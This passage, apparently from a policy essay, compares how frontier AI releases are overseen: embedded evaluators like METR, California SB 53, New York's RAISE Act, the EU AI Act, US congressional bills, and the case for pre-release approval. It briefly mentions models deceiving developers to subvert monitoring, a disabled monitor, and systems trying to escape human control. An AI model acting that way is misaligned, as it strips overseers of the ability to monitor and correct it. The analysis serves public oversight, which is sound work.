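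METR is also too small. It has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. Gyges doubts that METR could even keep a record of what Anthropic is doing.

The last reason is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisor, Anthropic can end METR's access. METR's staff know this, and it may affect how strongly they challenge the company.

Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, which address some of Gyges's concerns. Anthropic agrees that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It has also promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public funding could remove much of the worry about money. OpenAI's protocols for its own evaluators include conflict disclosures and cooling-off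 periods, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

METR's record is also some evidence against the first objection. It has criticised Anthropic's arguments severely and in public, which we would not expect from a reviewer doing Anthropic a favour. But METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk each time, so nobody has seen what happens when it concludes that a model is too dangerous to release.

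METR's size matters less if it only has to examine the most important claims, as Britain's nuclear inspectors do. But those inspectors can withhold permission, while METR couldn't stop a release even if it were perfectly independent and had 1,000 employees. Its lack of authority therefore seems the most serious of the three objections. Transluce makes a similar point about its own embedded assessments, which it says can't replace other kinds of transparency, accountability and oversight.

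Besides the vagueness of companies' safety claims, Cotra points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, a problem that better terms wouldn't fix. Bank supervisors have accounting rules and capital requirements to check against, while an evaluator at an AI company mostly has to decide what to measure as well as measure it.

### What the law requires

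#### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its requirements cover only those with revenue above $500 million a year. A large developer must

- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
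- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it is deployed, with a summary of its risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' role in them;
- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But developers write the frameworks themselves and can change them if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, so the law mostly holds them to their own standards.

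This gives companies a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate who criticised Anthropic's changes to its safety policy, also complains that the company wrote a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends this framework too, as necessary for flexibility. Both may be right, because a company that faces penalties for breaking any promise will sensibly keep its more ambitious promises out of the document the state enforces.

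#### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further and prohibited a developer from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would still have judged the risk first, without needing the state's approval, and the state could have sued it afterwards. But the law would have set a standard that the developer didn't write. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the Act closer to California's law.

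#### The European Union

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to set an acceptable level of risk in advance, with a safety margin, and to proceed only if the model meets it. They also give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time it goes on the market. The report is in effect a safety case, because it must justify why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

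The company doesn't need the AI Office to accept the report before it proceeds. The AI Office can ask questions, test the model or appoint experts to test it. If its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. Where necessary, the Commission can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, so a company with revenue of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. In California, fines can reach $1 million per violation.

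European law also provides the closest thing to an official counter-case. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU, and the alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. But nobody has to write an alert for a given model, and an alert doesn't suspend the model's release.

China is a partial exception. Companies there have to register public chatbots with the internet regulator, and in practice registration works much like approval. But the regulator mainly checks for banned content, not for the catastrophic risks that a frontier safety case covers.

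#### Where a critic could send a counter-case

Suppose the critic in the running example finished a counter-case in December 2026, two weeks before the planned release. The developer could read it or ignore it. An embedded evaluator might take up one of its points if the evaluator's agreement covered the subject.

California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. Under the law, these include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it, so the disabled monitor may not count. The critic's other points don't qualify because they are objections to an argument, not incidents.

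In Europe, companies that build products on a model have a right to complain to the AI Office that the model's developer broke the rules. Other critics can write to the AI Office or try to interest the scientific panel. None of these routes requires anyone to answer the counter-case before the model is released.

### Bills in Congress

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The requirements would be stricter for larger developers, and whether a company is covered would depend partly on how much it spends on AI research. OpenAI supports the independent audits, the first federal requirement of this kind it has backed (CBS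 News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

An audit can reveal that a company broke its own rules, but it doesn't stop a release unless somebody has the power to act on it. Two later proposals would add such powers. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, an original cosponsor of the bill, proposed revisions that would have the government assign the evaluators and let it order a developer to correct problems. The outline of a SAFE AI Act includes an emergency power to stop a model.

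Assigning evaluators would remove one of Gyges's objections, because a developer could no longer choose its own evaluator or send it away. An emergency power would let the government act against a model that is already causing trouble. But a release would still go ahead unless the government intervened, and the power's usefulness would depend on what officials had to prove before using it.

Anthropic shared its draft bill with Congress, and it leaked. Mowshowitz says the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and would have overridden a good deal of state law. Calvin complains that it would set an "enormously high bar" for the executive branch to block a model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the draft better. The standard of proof matters here because officials who had to demonstrate an imminent catastrophe before acting would be in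 much the same position as the engineers who had to prove that Challenger would fail.

### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who must show what | Standard | Is a counter-case required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Company leaders | Staff assess the risk in published reports | The leaders' own judgement | No, though outsiders review some reports |
| OpenAI's framework | Chief executive, but the board or the foundation's committee can intervene | Staff show that safeguards work, once a model is highly capable | Safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | No |
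| Google DeepMind's framework | Internal governance body | Staff write a safety case, once a model is highly capable | The safety case is adequate | No |
| White House Accord | The company | No legal burden on anyone | None in law | No |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The company | The state must prove a violation | Mostly the company's own framework | No |
| EU AI Act and Code | The company, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | The company justifies the risk, and the Commission must justify intervening | Acceptable risk, by criteria the company sets | No, though the scientific panel can send an alert |
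| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The company | The company must undergo independent audits | National standards for audits and risk assessments | No |
| Trahan's revisions and the SAFE AI Act outline | The company, unless the government orders a correction or an emergency stop | The government would probably have to justify its order | Not settled | No, though Trahan's evaluators would answer to the government |

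In several of these arrangements, the company has to produce evidence of safety. The people who decide inside the company can refuse a release if they remain unconvinced, but outsiders can't stop it for that reason alone and have to find grounds to intervene. In that sense, public authorities carry the burden of persuasion almost everywhere, even where the company has to produce the evidence.

### Should a release need approval?

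Supporters of lighter rules worry first about speed and competition. Obernolte wants regulation to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", and Franklin wants smaller companies to spend their time on new technology instead of federal paperwork. For much of the Trump administration, the White House put rapid progress ahead of guardrails to beat China. On this view, an American licence would delay American models while Chinese developers kept building theirs, and the world's most capable systems would come from companies that no American regulator could inspect.

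Some people who worry a great deal about AI make a related argument. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises the whole industry's standards, and he argues that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. After the Accord, Anthropic said more bluntly that "you can't do safety from second place". On this argument, a licence that slowed the most careful developer would let a less careful one take the lead.

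Supporters of mandatory approval reply that competition is why the decision shouldn't be left to the companies. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One careless developer could therefore lower the standard for others, whereas a licence would bind them all. This argument works within one country, but addressing the worry about China would take an international agreement or a lead large enough to remain ahead despite the delay.

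They also point to the conflict of interest. Gyges argues that societies rarely let an industry regulate itself, and that the usual exceptions are entertainment businesses such as film and video games, which, unlike AI companies, don't claim that their products threaten human survival. The power to withdraw a model afterwards does little good if the catastrophe can't be undone or the weights are already public.

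The most practical objection to approval is that the government may lack the expertise. If Cotra is right that nobody can yet reliably measure the risk of losing control, a government office would have to approve or refuse models on weak evidence, with fewer specialists than the companies have. It might approve everything and give the public false confidence, or refuse everything. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, also points out, according to EconoTimes, that much of what an AI agent can do depends on the software around the model. Better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so a regulator could approve a model and find months later that somebody had built a much more dangerous agent from it.

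But weak evidence from an immature science is a problem whoever decides, and the company also has a financial interest in the answer. So the argument from expertise is a better reason to let companies do most of the testing than to let them make the final decision.

#### What happens when the regulator is busy

Requiring approval and having a power to stop a release differ in practice when the regulator does nothing. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that developers want to release 30 frontier models a year, the regulator has enough staff to examine ten, and one model in 20 is too dangerous to release. On average, 19 of the 20 unexamined models are safe and one is dangerous. All 20 wait if release requires approval, but go ahead if the regulator only has a power to stop releases.

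Approval is the better rule here if one dangerous release would do more harm than delaying 19 safe models. But if the regulator can tell which ten models deserve attention, it would probably examine the dangerous one, and a power to stop releases would do nearly as well as approval with much less delay. Incident reports and embedded evaluators could help the regulator choose, which makes them more valuable than their lack of formal power suggests.

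American drug regulation has a compromise that both sides of the AI dispute should be able to tolerate. A company that wants to start testing a new drug on people files its evidence with the FDA and normally waits 30 days. If the FDA doesn't object, the trial can begin. If it has serious doubts, it can impose a "clinical hold" until the company resolves them. A similar rule for AI would give the regulator time to read a safety case and critics time to file a counter-case, but the developer could go ahead if the regulator didn't respond by the deadline. An understaffed regulator would still let some dangerous models through, so the rule would suit models that their developers can switch off. Requiring explicit approval seems easier to justify for models with published weights, which developers can't switch off.

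#### Approval before release may come too late

A model that acts against instructions could do harm before the public gets access to it, because companies often use their best models internally first, to write code and do research. The arrangements described so far don't account for this. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess this risk in a pilot exercise, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The exercise was voluntary, and METR had no power to restrict what the companies did with the models.

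A rule that applied only at release would not cover this period and might even lengthen it, because a company waiting for permission could keep using the model internally. Requiring approval for internal use would cover it but would be much more intrusive, since the regulator would have to decide which experiments a company could run on its own computers. A narrower option is to require a safety case only before a model gets wide access to its developer's code, training systems or security controls. Google DeepMind's framework already applies safety case reviews to some large internal deployments, though the reviewers are Google employees.
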